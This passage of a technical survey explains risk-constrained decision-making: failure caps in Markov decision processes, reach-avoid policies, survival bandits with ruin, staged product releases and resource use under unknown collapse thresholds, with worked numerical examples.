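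The cap holds only on average. A passenger whose vehicle takes the short route faces a 1% risk, twice the cap. If the operator cares about the fleet as a whole, it doesn't need to randomize, because sending four of every nine trips by the short route gives the same failure rate.

The Bellman equation also no longer holds under a cap, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes. The best action in one state can depend on how much risk the policy takes in states that this trip will never visit. Suppose half of all days are foggy. The short route fails 0.6% of the time on clear days and 1.4% on foggy ones, while the long route always fails 0.1% of the time. With a cap of 0.5% averaged over all days, the vehicle should take the short route on every clear day and on 23% of foggy days, for an average time of 17.7 minutes. Applying the cap to each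 kind of day separately would raise the average to 18.9 minutes. The better policy exceeds 0.5% on clear days, when added risk saves the most time, and stays below it on foggy days.

A penalty can restore the Bellman equation. On foggy days, the two routes tie at a penalty of 20/0.013, or about 1,538 minutes. At this penalty the short route is clearly better on clear days, as the capped policy requires, but the choice in fog is left open, and only the cap determines the 23% figure. In the original example, the corresponding penalty is 2,222 minutes. Both routes and every mixture of them are then equally good, so no single penalty can single out the policy of using the short route 44% of the time.

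### Solving for expected visits

The standard method for a constrained MDP doesn't look for a policy directly. It looks for q(s, a), the expected number of times during a trip that the vehicle is in state s and takes action a. Expected cost and the chance of failure are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large:

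minimise Σ c(s, a) q(s, a)

subject to Σ f(s, a) q(s, a) ≤ cap,

where f(s, a) is the probability that the action leads straight to failure. The visits must also be consistent with the way the vehicle moves. For every state s in which the trip is still under way,

Σ over a of q(s, a) = α(s) + Σ over s′ and a of p(s | s′, a) q(s′, a),

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side counts departures from s and the right side counts arrivals, including the start. No q may be negative.

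With two routes, the programme is to minimise 10x + 30y subject to x + y = 1 and 0.01x + 0.001y ≤ 0.005. The solution is x = 4/9 and y = 5/9. In general, the policy takes action a in state s with probability q(s, a) divided by the sum of q over all actions in that state. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) credits this construction to Altman.

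The solution seldom needs much randomness. With one cap, a vehicle choosing among a hundred routes never needs to mix more than two. This is because a linear programme has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible set. Here there are two equations, one making the route probabilities sum to one and one for the cap, so at most two routes have positive probability at a corner. The classical bound on the number of deterministic policies that need to be mixed is one more than the number of constraints. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) lowers this bound for a class of long-run average problems when some of the constraints aren't binding or duplicate one another.

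### Reaching the goal before failing

The remaining repair is to ignore cost and maximise the probability of reaching the goal before entering a forbidden state. Control engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) traces the discrete-time form of the problem to work by Summers and Lygeros in 2010, which extended earlier methods for keeping a system safe.

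Some versions add a deadline. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) looks for the starting states from which a system has more than a given probability of reaching its target in time without first entering the forbidden region. A deadline can reverse the choice of route. If the vehicle has only 20 minutes, it succeeds 99% of the time on the short route and never on the long one.

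Minimizing cost can also be a secondary aim. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting a worker. The vehicle should use as little battery power as possible while keeping its chance of success above a threshold. From states where no policy can meet the threshold, it should only try to raise that chance.

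Their learning method uses a discounted value that is guaranteed not to exceed the true chance of success. On long trips it can be far below that chance, because an arrival after T steps counts only γ^T. With γ = 0.99 per minute, the 30-minute route would score about 0.74, although it succeeds 99.9% of the time. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average discount on successful trips. This recovers 0.999 here, but in general the corrected figure is an estimate that is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

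If every trip ends in arrival or failure, capping the probability of failure at 0.5% is the same as requiring a success probability of at least 99.5%. The two requirements differ when the vehicle can stop somewhere safe and stay there, because a parked vehicle satisfies any cap on failure without ever arriving.

### Giving up for good

In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) maximise a controller's probability of reaching the goal subject to a cap on its probability of ever failing. They show that the usual kind of policy can be almost useless for this problem.

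Their example amounts to a vehicle waiting at a dangerous crossing. In each round it can wait, which is safe, or try to cross. With one choice of their parameters, an attempt succeeds 9% of the time, destroys the vehicle 1% of the time, and otherwise leaves it where it was. A vehicle that keeps trying will eventually cross with probability 0.9 and be lost with probability 0.1. Suppose the cap on the probability of loss is 9%.

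A stationary policy uses the same probabilities whenever the vehicle is in the same state. If it tries to cross with probability one half in each round, the vehicle eventually crosses or is lost, and the chance of loss is still 10%. Lowering the probability of trying to one in a thousand only makes this take longer. The only stationary policy within the cap is never to try, so the vehicle never crosses.

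| Policy at the crossing | Crosses | Lost | Waits for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Try with any fixed positive probability per round | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Decide once: keep trying with probability 0.9, otherwise never try | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Try 21 times, then stop | 80.2% | 8.9% | 10.9% |

A single random decision at the start works because the vehicle sticks to it. Under a stationary policy, the vehicle decides again every round, so after waiting a thousand rounds it may still try in the next. A vehicle with a clock doesn't need to remember its decision. It can try with a probability that falls over time, from 90% in the first round to 52% in the 21st and 4% in the 51st, and have the same 81% chance of crossing. The hazards in later rounds then have a finite sum, so there is a positive chance that the vehicle never crosses and is never lost.

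The gap can be arbitrarily close to one. If persistent attempts end in loss 1% of the time and the cap is 0.99%, the best policy crosses with probability 0.98, while every stationary policy within the cap has no chance of crossing. This result depends on the cap being just below the 1% risk. Raising the cap to 1% would allow a stationary policy to cross 99% of the time.

Randomness matters much less than the ability to stop. A policy that tries 21 times and then waits is not random, and it comes within one percentage point of the best policy. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, find a similar pattern when the objective is to minimise the chance that total reward over a fixed number of rounds falls below a target. The best policy for that objective needs no randomness but may depend on the past.

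The standard linear programme has trouble here because the vehicle can end up in several states it will never leave. At the crossing, it may reach the far side, be lost or wait for ever. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) obtains an optimal stationary policy from long-run frequencies, but it assumes that the system always settles into a single recurring set of states.

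Omidi and colleagues therefore use two sets of variables. For each state and action, z(s, a) is the share of time spent there in the long run, and y(s, a) describes the visits on the way. They maximise the total z in goal states, subject to the cap on the total z in forbidden states. The long-run shares must balance:

Σ over a of z(s, a) = Σ over s′ and a of p(s | s′, a) z(s′, a).

The visits on the way must connect them to the start:

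Σ over a of [ z(s, a) + y(s, a) ] = α(s) + Σ over s′ and a of p(s | s′, a) y(s′, a).

At the crossing, the solution is z = 0.1 for waiting and y = 9 for trying. One vehicle in ten ends up waiting forever, and vehicles make nine attempts on average. The second equation holds because 0.1 + 9 = 1 + 0.9 × 9.

To turn the solution into a policy, Omidi and colleagues adapt a method by Krass and Vrieze. The vehicle begins with the actions given by y. In each round, it switches permanently to the actions given by z with probability z/(z + y), calculated for its current state. Here, the vehicle gives up permanently with probability 0.1/9.1, or 1.1%, before each attempt. The policy needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the switch has happened, and it reaches the optimum of the linear programme in every problem that has a solution.

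*On reachability of Markov chains* (Ávila and Junca, 2018) had already expressed reach-avoid problems as long-run averages and solved them by linear programming. Omidi and colleagues derive the same programme but show that the stationary policy built from its solution can be suboptimal. In z, any vehicle still at the crossing in the long run is waiting. A stationary policy based on z therefore waits from the first round and never crosses, although the programme gives a value of 81%.

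The difficulty comes from combining a goal with a binding cap. The stationary construction is optimal if the cap isn't binding, and when the only aim is to avoid failure, a single stationary policy gives the best chance of avoiding it from every starting state.

Omidi and colleagues also tested a ship in a simulated river with random winds. The ship must reach a port without hitting an island or the banks, and can anchor permanently in shallow water along the way.

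| Required chance of staying safe | Reaches port | Anchors for ever | Hits the island or a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
| 85% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| 65% | 66.9% | 0 | 33.1% |

At the strictest level, the ship nearly always gives up. The 65% safety requirement has no effect, because the policy most likely to reach port is already safe 66.9% of the time.

Switching helped much less here than at the crossing. Over 12 safety levels, it raised the chance of reaching port by 0 to 16% relative to the stationary policy built from the same solution. The largest gain was from 13.8% to 16.0%, at a required safety of 93.2%. These gains may overstate the value of memory, because another stationary policy might have done better than the one in the comparison.

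## A learner living off a limited budget

The ship's controller was given the odds of every wind in advance, but a learner has to discover the odds by trial and error and may run out of money before finding a good arm.

Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, named this situation the survival bandit. The learner starts with a budget of B units. Each pull raises or lowers the budget, and play ends when the budget runs out. They asked how to define regret when the learner wants both a high reward and a low chance of ruin, whether results for related bandits apply, and what method would solve the problem.

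Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, gave the first theoretical answers. Their main model has K arms, each pull yields +1, 0 or −1, and play lasts at most T rounds. Their examples include a clinical trial of several medicines, which an ethics committee stops if the total effect on patients falls too low, and an investor who reinvests all gains. They assume that at least one arm offers some chance of never going broke, since otherwise every policy eventually loses the whole budget.

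### Two arms with known odds

Suppose first that the learner knows the odds, starts with 3 units and can play 1,000 rounds. Arm A gains a unit with probability 0.1 and loses one with probability 0.02. Arm B gains a unit with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.3. Otherwise the budget stays the same. The average gain per round is 0.08 units for A and 0.3 units for B.

By the gambler's ruin formula, the chance of ever going broke is (0.02/0.10)³ = 0.008 on A and (0.3/0.6)³ = 0.125 on B.

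| Policy | Chance of ruin | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A (risk-minimising) | 0.8% | 79 |
| Always B (greedy) | 12.5% | 263 |
| A until the budget reaches 6, then B for good | 2.3% | 285 |
| A with 3 units or fewer, B with 4 or more | 1.3% | 291 |

Starting with A raises the budget from 3 to 6 in about 37 rounds. Over those rounds it earns about 8 units less than playing B would, but it prevents more than four fifths of the ruins. The last policy does even better because it returns to A whenever the budget falls back to 3.

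Among policies that use A below a fixed budget threshold and B at or above it, the best threshold depends on the horizon. It is 4 units for horizons between about 550 and 2,500 rounds. Over longer horizons there is more to lose, so the best threshold rises to 5 units and stays there until the horizon reaches about 12,000 rounds.

The arm with the best ratio of gains to losses can differ from the arm with the highest mean only because some pulls change nothing. If every pull won or lost one unit, the same arm would be best on both measures, and the learner would need to find only that arm. Riou and colleagues include zero rewards for this reason.

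### What one wrong pull costs

Over a long horizon, the expected total reward is roughly a product:

expected reward ≈ chance of survival × expected reward if ruin were impossible.

For arm B this gives 0.875 × 300 = 262.5, and the exact figure is 262.9. Riou and colleagues offer the formula as an intuition and prove their results separately. A learner who goes broke loses B units, which is negligible compared with what a survivor earns over a long horizon. A survivor's budget usually grows to around √T within the first √T rounds, which are only a small part of the horizon, and ruin is very unlikely after that.

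This product is why early mistakes do so much harm. Suppose a learner has 3 units and chooses between two arms. Each pull wins or loses one unit, and the better arm wins 60% of the time while the worse one wins 50%. A learner who always uses the better arm goes broke with probability 29.6%. Using the worse arm for just the first pull raises this to 32.1%. Over 1,000 rounds, that single pull reduces expected winnings by about 5 units, nearly all of it because ruin is more likely. If the learner started with 20 units, the same pull would raise the chance of ruin by only 0.0025 percentage points and reduce expected winnings by about 0.2 units.

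In an ordinary bandit, good algorithms keep the total regret to the order of log T. No policy can do this here for every possible set of odds. Before the first pull, the learner has no evidence about which arm is better, so any policy must choose the wrong arm at least half the time for one of the two ways of labelling them. That mistake raises the chance of ruin by an amount that doesn't depend on T, but the reward lost to ruin is proportional to T. The expected loss is therefore also proportional to T, and in the example it is at least 2.5 units per 1,000 rounds. Riou and colleagues use the same argument about the first pull to prove the general result.

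They therefore look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that any other policy that does better on one instance does worse on another. This requirement is weak. If ruin is the only concern, always playing the first arm on the list meets it, because a policy that ever tries another arm has a higher chance of ruin when the first arm is the only good one. Pareto optimality alone doesn't determine how a learner should treat arms it knows nothing about.

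### A lower bound on ruin

The main theorem about ruin compares a policy with a benchmark. Choose a positive share α for each arm, with the shares adding up to 1. The benchmark probability of ruin is the product over all arms of

(loss probability / gain probability)^(αB),

where any ratio above 1 counts as 1. If a policy has a lower probability of ruin than the benchmark on some instance, it has a higher one on another.

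With equal shares, the benchmark ruin probability for arms A and B is 0.2^1.5 × 0.5^1.5, or 3.2%. A policy that always plays the first arm listed does much better when that arm is A, with a ruin probability of 0.8%. But if B were listed first, the same policy would have a ruin probability of 12.5%.

The proof starts from the assumption that every arm loses money on average. Any policy then goes broke, and the policy determines how the losses divide among the arms. Good arms can produce the same results by bad luck, and the learner can't tell the difference while it is happening. The chance of ruin on the good arms is therefore at least the chance that they produce results like those of the losing arms until the budget runs out.

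For each arm, the proof measures how unlikely this imitation is per unit lost. If an arm has reward distribution F and Q is a distribution with a negative mean, the measure is

γ(F) = the smallest value, over all such Q, of KL(Q‖F) / (mean loss under Q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results drawn from Q become improbable under F. For arm A, the most likely imitation swaps the chances of gaining and losing, so it loses 10% and gains 2% of the time. Its divergence is 0.08 log 5 and its mean loss is 0.08, so γ is log 5. This gives e^(−γB) = 0.2^B, which is the gambler's ruin formula again.

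### An allowance for each arm

Riou and colleagues describe a family of policies, called EXPLOIT, that achieve the benchmark exactly. The learner divides its budget into an allowance for each arm, such as 2 units for A and 1 for B. It may pull the arms in any order, but must stop pulling an arm once the net loss from that arm reaches its allowance.

The learner goes broke only if every arm uses up its allowance. The arms' results are independent, so in the example the chance of ruin is 0.2² × 0.5 = 2%. If B got the larger allowance instead, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.5² = 5%. A learner who doesn't know which arm is safer has no reason to prefer either split, and with enough units would give each arm the same allowance.

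The order of pulls doesn't affect the chance of ruin, because it changes when an arm uses up its allowance but not whether it eventually would. The learner can therefore choose the order that earns the most. EXPLOIT-UCB does this with UCB, a standard bandit algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often, and plays the arm with the highest total.

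The drawback is that the learner can permanently lose access to the best arm. With an allowance of 1, B has a 50% chance of being dropped, often after its first pull. The learner then uses A for the rest of the game, if A lasts. EXPLOIT-UCB earns about 0.19 per round in the long run, averaged over all outcomes, including ruin. A learner with the same 2% chance of ruin who could always go back to B would earn 0.29.

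If one of the K arms never loses, a learner with at least K units can avoid ruin by always playing the arm with the highest average so far. It drops any other arm once that arm's average becomes negative, and by then it has lost at most one unit on that arm.

### Exploring once the budget has grown

A learner whose budget has grown can afford to give a rejected arm another chance. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE starts like EXPLOIT-UCB, but when the budget reaches nB² it restarts and divides the larger budget into new allowances. It restarts again at 2nB², 3nB² and so on. (The name refers to a "doubling trick" common in learning theory, although these levels rise in equal steps.)

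The restarts add almost no risk. If p is the chance of ruin from the initial budget B, the chance from nB² is about p^(nB), because the budget is nB times as large and each allowance grows in proportion. Summing over all the restarts gives an extra chance of ruin of at most

p^(nB) / (1 − p^(nB)).

With a budget of 9, a p of 6.4% and n = 1, this is about 2 in 100 billion. If the learner survives, its average reward per round approaches that of the best arm, as a good algorithm's does in an ordinary bandit.

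With a fixed n, even a small extra risk reduces expected reward by an amount proportional to T. Riou and colleagues therefore let n grow with the horizon and recommend n = log T. They prove that the resulting policy is Pareto-optimal for reward. It requires the horizon in advance, and they conjecture that no policy without that information can be Pareto-optimal on all instances. The example with known odds suggests why, since even there the best budget at which to switch from A to B depends on how many rounds remain.

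Knowing the horizon also helps near the end, because a learner with more units than remaining rounds can't go broke and can treat the rest of the game as an ordinary bandit.

These guarantees concern very long horizons and can be of little use over 1,000 rounds. For the learner with 3 units, the recommended n is 7 and the first restart comes at 63 units. If the learner has lost access to B early on, it takes about 760 rounds on average to reach 63 units with A, which leaves few rounds to benefit from B.

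The theory is less complete for rewards that can take any value between −1 and 1. An arm's last loss may exceed what is left of its allowance and use up budget meant for another arm, so the learner has to stop using each arm a little early. The upper and lower bounds on the probability of ruin then differ by the equivalent of at most K + 1 units of budget. It is an open question whether the policy is still Pareto-optimal.

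### How learners fare in simulations

*Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, 2021) tested standard algorithms on ten arms that win or lose one unit per pull, with chances of winning from 45% to 55%. The learner started with 10 units. A learner that always played the best arm survived 5,000 rounds 86% of the time. UCB survived only 25% of the time, no better than always playing the worst of the arms with a positive mean. A simpler rule, which picks an arm at random 10% of the time and otherwise plays the one with the best average so far, survived 37% of the time.

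Regret comes partly from ruin and partly from playing inferior arms while still in the game. The simple rule lost 70% of what the best arm would earn, with about 57 percentage points due to ruin. UCB lost 91%, with about 71 points due to ruin, because it explores heavily at the start, when losses are most likely to ruin the learner.

Riou and colleagues measure performance by survival regret, defined as

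(1 − p) μ*T − expected total reward,

where p is the benchmark probability of ruin with equal shares and μ* is the highest mean reward of any arm. For arms A and B, the benchmark reward is 290.5. Always playing A has a survival regret of 211, always playing B has 28, and switching from A to B at 6 units has 5. The policy with a line at 4 units has a slightly negative survival regret, because it knows the odds and the benchmark doesn't assume that knowledge.

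The experiments compared the paper's algorithms with UCB and Thompson sampling on three arms for up to 20,000 rounds. Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean for each arm from the current posterior distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. The table shows how often each learner went broke, with n = 10 for EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE. The last column is the theoretical chance of ruin for any EXPLOIT policy with equal allowances and no limit on rounds.

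| Budget | Mean rewards of the arms | UCB | Thompson sampling | EXPLOIT-UCB | EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE | EXPLOIT in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10, 0.05, −0.20 | 10% | 30% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| 9 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.10 | 15% | 31% | 9% | 8% | 7.2% |
| 9 | 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 9% | 18% | 7% | 4% | 6.8% |
| 9 | 0.04, 0.01, −0.10 | 57% | 75% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| 30 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.10 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.02% |
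| 30 | 0.01, 0.002, −0.10 | 68% | 76% | 50% | 56% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 200 runs, or 500 in the last row, so differences of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Thompson sampling clearly runs out of budget most often, although it performs very well in ordinary bandits. In the second setting with a budget of 30, where ruin is rare, it again had the lowest survival regret.

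A low chance of ruin did not guarantee low survival regret. In the first setting, EXPLOIT-UCB had about the same survival regret as Thompson sampling, despite going broke much less often. The best arm in that setting has a 51% chance of using up its allowance of 3 units, which usually leaves the learner with an arm that earns half as much. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE with n = 10 had the lowest survival regret in this setting by a clear margin. In the third setting, EXPLOIT-UCB did worse than Thompson sampling.

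In the fourth setting, not knowing the odds makes a learner much more likely to go broke. A learner who knew which arm was safest and always played it would go broke 13% of the time, compared with at least 40% for every learner in the table.

Some results don't fit the description of EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE. Riou and colleagues also tried n = 100, for which the first restart requires a budget of 8,100. Even the best arm in these settings gains only about 2,000 units on average in 20,000 rounds, so the algorithm should have behaved like EXPLOIT-UCB. Yet in the fourth setting it went broke in 54% of runs, compared with 40% for EXPLOIT-UCB, and had much lower survival regret. The simulated version may have restarted earlier than it should under the published rule. If so, the experiments support the idea of exploring more as the budget grows, but are weaker evidence for the recommended value of n.

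Other researchers have looked for practical rules without such guarantees. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) proposes a variant of UCB for many kinds of bandit problem and tests it on the survival bandit, measuring survival rate and remaining budget.

### Putting a weight on ruin

So far, ruin has mattered only because it ends the rewards. A learner who dislikes ruin for other reasons can subtract a penalty from the expected reward, equal to some weight times the probability of ruin. In the example with arms A and B, the best line stays at 4 units until the weight reaches about 450, which is one and a half times the expected total reward. Above that weight, the learner does better by moving the line to 5, which lowers the expected reward by 1.7 units and the chance of ruin from 1.3% to 0.9%.

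When the odds are unknown, the learner can estimate both terms by bootstrapping. It samples with replacement from each arm's past rewards to simulate how its budget might change, then chooses the arm with the best average result after the penalty.

This approach needs no formula for the chance of ruin and works for rewards of any size. However, resampling can't produce a loss that the learner hasn't yet seen. Arm A has a 67% chance of showing no losses in its first 20 pulls, and arm B has a 34% chance of showing none in its first three. After a loss-free start like these, the method would treat the arm as perfectly safe, however large the weight on ruin, unless it included some allowance for unseen losses.

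### Budgets that only shrink

An older model, the budgeted bandit, looks similar but is much easier. Each pull has a cost, which comes out of a fixed budget, and rewards go into a separate account, so the budget never recovers. Every learner eventually runs out, which doesn't count as failure. The aim is to earn as much as possible before then.

The learner should prefer the arm with the highest ratio of reward to cost. With a budget of 100, an arm that pays 0.5 and costs 1 per pull earns 50, while an arm that pays 0.9 and costs 2 earns 45. The calculation is the same under a constant hazard, where the best arm has the highest ratio of reward to hazard.

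A wrong pull in a budgeted bandit wastes a small part of the budget and has no further effect. If every pull uses 1 unit of budget, choosing an arm with a mean reward of 0.5 over one with a mean of 0.7 loses 0.2 on average. In the survival bandit with 3 units and 1,000 rounds, a wrong pull with the same difference in mean reward lost 5. A learner whose budget only shrinks can therefore explore early, and Riou and colleagues cite several algorithms whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the budget.

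"Bandits with knapsacks" extend this model to several resources, which may include time. Riou and colleagues discuss a version by Kumar and Kleinberg in which pulls can refill the budget. This version achieves regret of order log T, but only by assuming the learner has an arm that replenishes the resources without risk. Investors and patients in trials seldom have such an option.

Risk-averse bandits, which penalise arms with variable rewards, don't solve the problem either. They have no budget, so a learner who knows the odds makes the same choice between A and B whether it has 3 units or 300. Perotto and colleagues conclude that their version of the survival bandit can't be reduced to a budgeted or a risk-averse bandit, which answers one of the questions from 2019.

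### Releasing a product in stages

Companies often release a software update to a small share of users and expand the release if nothing goes wrong. *Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) treats this as a bandit problem with a budget for harm. The company decides in advance how much total damage the update may do to a business measure, and what probability of exceeding that limit it will accept. It then tries to reach half of its users as quickly as possible.

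The method divides the accepted risk among the stages by limiting the hazard in each stage t to Δ_t. With ten stages and an overall limit of 5%, each stage can have a hazard of about 0.5%. If the number of stages is unlimited, Δ_t can fall like 1/t².

At each stage, the method uses the results so far to predict the damage from treating a given number of users, and chooses the largest number that keeps the predicted risk within Δ_t. Good early results therefore speed up the release. The company never observes the damage directly, because it can't see how the same users would have behaved without the update. It has to estimate that behavior from a comparison group.

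In simulations with a 5% limit, the budget ran out in 1.2 to 1.5% of cases, even when the data had features that the statistical model ignored, such as extreme values. But when the update's effect got worse at every stage, the budget ran out in 18% of cases. The method assumes that later stages will resemble earlier ones, so it kept underestimating the damage. Li and colleagues suggest reserving part of the budget for later stages if the effect is still changing.

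Li and colleagues also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users because the individual data were private. The company's data scientists had set the pace without an explicit budget, but their schedule was close to the one the method chose with a 1% risk limit and part of the budget held back. A method based on Thompson sampling either expanded too quickly at first or progressed too slowly, depending on its tuning.

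If this budget runs out, the release ends but the company stays in business. The company can also avoid the risk entirely by not releasing the update, just as a vehicle can meet any cap on failure by staying parked. The method therefore needs speed as a separate objective.

### Users who may leave

A recommender system faces a milder kind of ruin when a bored user closes the app. *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* models a system that has to experiment to learn which type of item a user likes best. In this model, the best time to experiment depends on the user's mood.

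Suppose a user leaves after disliking two items in a row. The best type of item pleases the user 80% of the time, and an alternative does 60% of the time. If the system always shows the best type, the user will like 24 more items on average before leaving if they liked the last one, and 20 if they disliked it. Showing the alternative once and then returning to the best type lowers that average by 1 in the first case and by 5 in the second, where another dislike would end the visit.

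The *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* algorithms therefore experiment mainly after a success. After a liked item, they rank each type by an optimistic estimate of its appeal, which favours types they have seldom tried. After a disliked item, they use a pessimistic estimate, which favours types with a long record of success. (If the pattern of departures makes mistakes more costly after a success, they do the reverse.)

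Total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of visits, and one version of the algorithm achieves the lowest possible growth rate. Regret can grow this slowly because, after a departure ends a visit, the system can apply what it learned to the next one, as the hospital could with its patients. A learner in a survival bandit has only one budget, so after a mistake that uses it up, there are no later choices to improve.

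## A resource with an unknown collapse point

People who share a fishery or an aquifer may get no warning before it collapses, unlike a learner who can watch a budget shrink and change course before it runs out. *Threatening thresholds* (Diekert 2017) describes an underground reservoir that rain refills every year. If the users let the water table fall too low, salt water seeps in and permanently spoils the reservoir. Nobody knows the level at which this happens, but the current level of use must be safe because salt water has not yet seeped in.

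The collapse point is a fixed level of use. Any amount up to it is harmless, however often the users take it, and anything above it destroys the resource. If the resource survives one level of use, all lower levels are safe too. The users can find out how much higher the collapse point lies only by taking more and risking collapse. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon. Someone who has seen many balloons burst has a good idea of what size is safe, but can't tell when this particular one will burst.

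In the first-failure game, each success made the next round on the same arm look a little safer. Here, if we treat each level of use as an arm, a single success shows that the level is safe. It also makes a further step of a given size more dangerous, because the collapse point must lie in the remaining range.

### One step or none

Suppose the collapse point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A user who takes x earns x in that period if x is below the collapse point. Otherwise the resource collapses, and the user earns nothing in that period or any later one.

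The resource survives as long as the highest level ever tried, m, is below the collapse point. For a user who starts out knowing that level s is safe, the probability of this is

(1 − m)/(1 − s).

It doesn't matter how many steps the user took to reach m, or how long they stayed there. Since use in any period is at most m, expected income in that period is at most m(1 − m)/(1 − s), which is largest at m = 1/2. A user who starts below 1/2 and goes straight to 1/2 has this maximum expected income in every period, so no other policy does better, whatever the horizon or discount factor.

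Going there in two steps only loses income. A user who starts from zero and tries 1/4 first expects 0.19 in the first period instead of 0.25, and still has a 50% chance of collapse by the time they reach 1/2. If s is already 1/2 or more, any increase in m lowers expected income, so the user should never expand.

| Level already known to be safe | Income per period without expansion | Best level | Chance of collapse | Expected income per period at the best level |
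|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 29% | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Never expanding minimises risk and earns the amounts in the second column. A user who starts at zero and follows this policy never earns anything. A user at 0.4 who stays there gives up an expected gain of only 0.017 per period and avoids the one-in-six chance of losing everything that comes with the reward-maximising policy. From 1/2 upwards, the two policies are the same.

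Expansion stops being worthwhile because the user has more to lose and each step carries more risk. A step of 0.1 has a 10% chance of causing a collapse if it starts from zero, 20% if it starts from 0.5 and 50% if it starts from 0.8.

Diekert proves the one-step result for any concave utility function and any prior under which a further step never becomes safer as the safe level rises. Under these conditions, a user should expand in the first period or not at all, and the best step gets smaller as the safe level rises. In his version, the user keeps the income from the period in which the collapse happens. This barely changes the best level for a patient user (0.505 when starting from zero in the simple model with a discount factor of 0.99), but a greedy user would take everything at once.

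### When smaller steps are better

So far, a collapse has been equally bad however far the user overshot. Suppose it also carries a penalty of k times the overshoot. A jump from 0 to 1/2 overshoots by 1/8 on average, counting the cases without a collapse as zero. Stopping at 1/4 on the way halves this to 1/16. The stop lowers the expected penalty by k/16 and income by 1/16, so, leaving discounting aside, it is worthwhile if k is above 1. Diekert likewise finds that gradual expansion is worthwhile only if going further makes the aftermath sufficiently worse. Users may also expand gradually because they can't expand faster.

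Both reasons apply to climate policy. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, simulate a policymaker who doesn't know how much warming will permanently change the climate's behavior, and who learns in each period from the climate's response. The possibility of such a change raises the optimal carbon tax, by an amount that grows over time, and lowers optimal peak warming by up to 0.5 °C. Diekert attributes the policymaker's learning over many periods to the greater damage from a larger overshoot and to the time an economy needs to adjust its capital.

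Sometimes the user would like to take small steps infinitely fast. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) considers reserves that fluctuate at random and tip when they fall to an unknown level. The user learns about that level only when reserves reach a new minimum. In some cases, the best policy is to let reserves grow to a limit that depends on their lowest level so far, and extract only the excess. In others, it is best to extract a lump sum first.

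In some cases, there is also no best policy. The user would like to draw reserves down to a certain level in one go, but only if this doesn't cross the tipping point. Extracting quickly but continuously lets the user notice the tipping point on reaching it. Faster extraction brings the value closer to its upper limit, but no finite speed reaches that limit.

### A fixed threshold or a recurring hazard

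Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, analysed catastrophes that cut a society's consumption to zero. These can be temporary, such as radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, or permanent, such as accidentally using up a resource that has no substitute. A permanent catastrophe in effect shortens the planning horizon. In the same year, Murray Kemp studied how to eat a cake of unknown size, an early model of a fixed but unknown limit.

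Many later models instead give the resource a hazard that recurs in every period. To see the difference, suppose the collapse point in the simple model changes at random each period. Using x then carries a hazard of x every time, and a user who always takes x has an expected discounted income of

x(1 − x) / (1 − γ(1 − x)).

This is largest at x = √(1 − γ) / (1 + √(1 − γ)), or about 0.09 if the discount factor γ is 0.99.

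| | Fixed unknown collapse point | New collapse point each period |
|---|---|---|
| Best use, starting from zero, γ = 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Best use, starting from zero, γ = 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Hazard of using 0.5 again after 100 safe periods | 0 | 50% |
| Benefit of cutting back from a level that was safe | None | Lower hazard in every later period |
| Chance of never collapsing under the best policy | 50% | 0 |

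If the collapse point is fixed, the user takes one large risk and then none. Under a recurring hazard, high use adds risk in every period, so a more patient user is better off using less of the resource.

Tsur and Zemel, in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity And Ecological Events*, also find that the type of uncertainty changes the best policy. They had shown in 1994 that if the threshold is fixed but unknown, there is a range of use levels at which a user should stay. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, prove this result under weaker assumptions. A user below the range should expand to its lower end, and a user above it should cut back, but only because use is higher than they would want even without any threat. In the simple model, the range runs from 1/2 to 1. If a collapse is bound to come, Liski and Salanié's model instead has a single long-run target,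 whatever the starting level.

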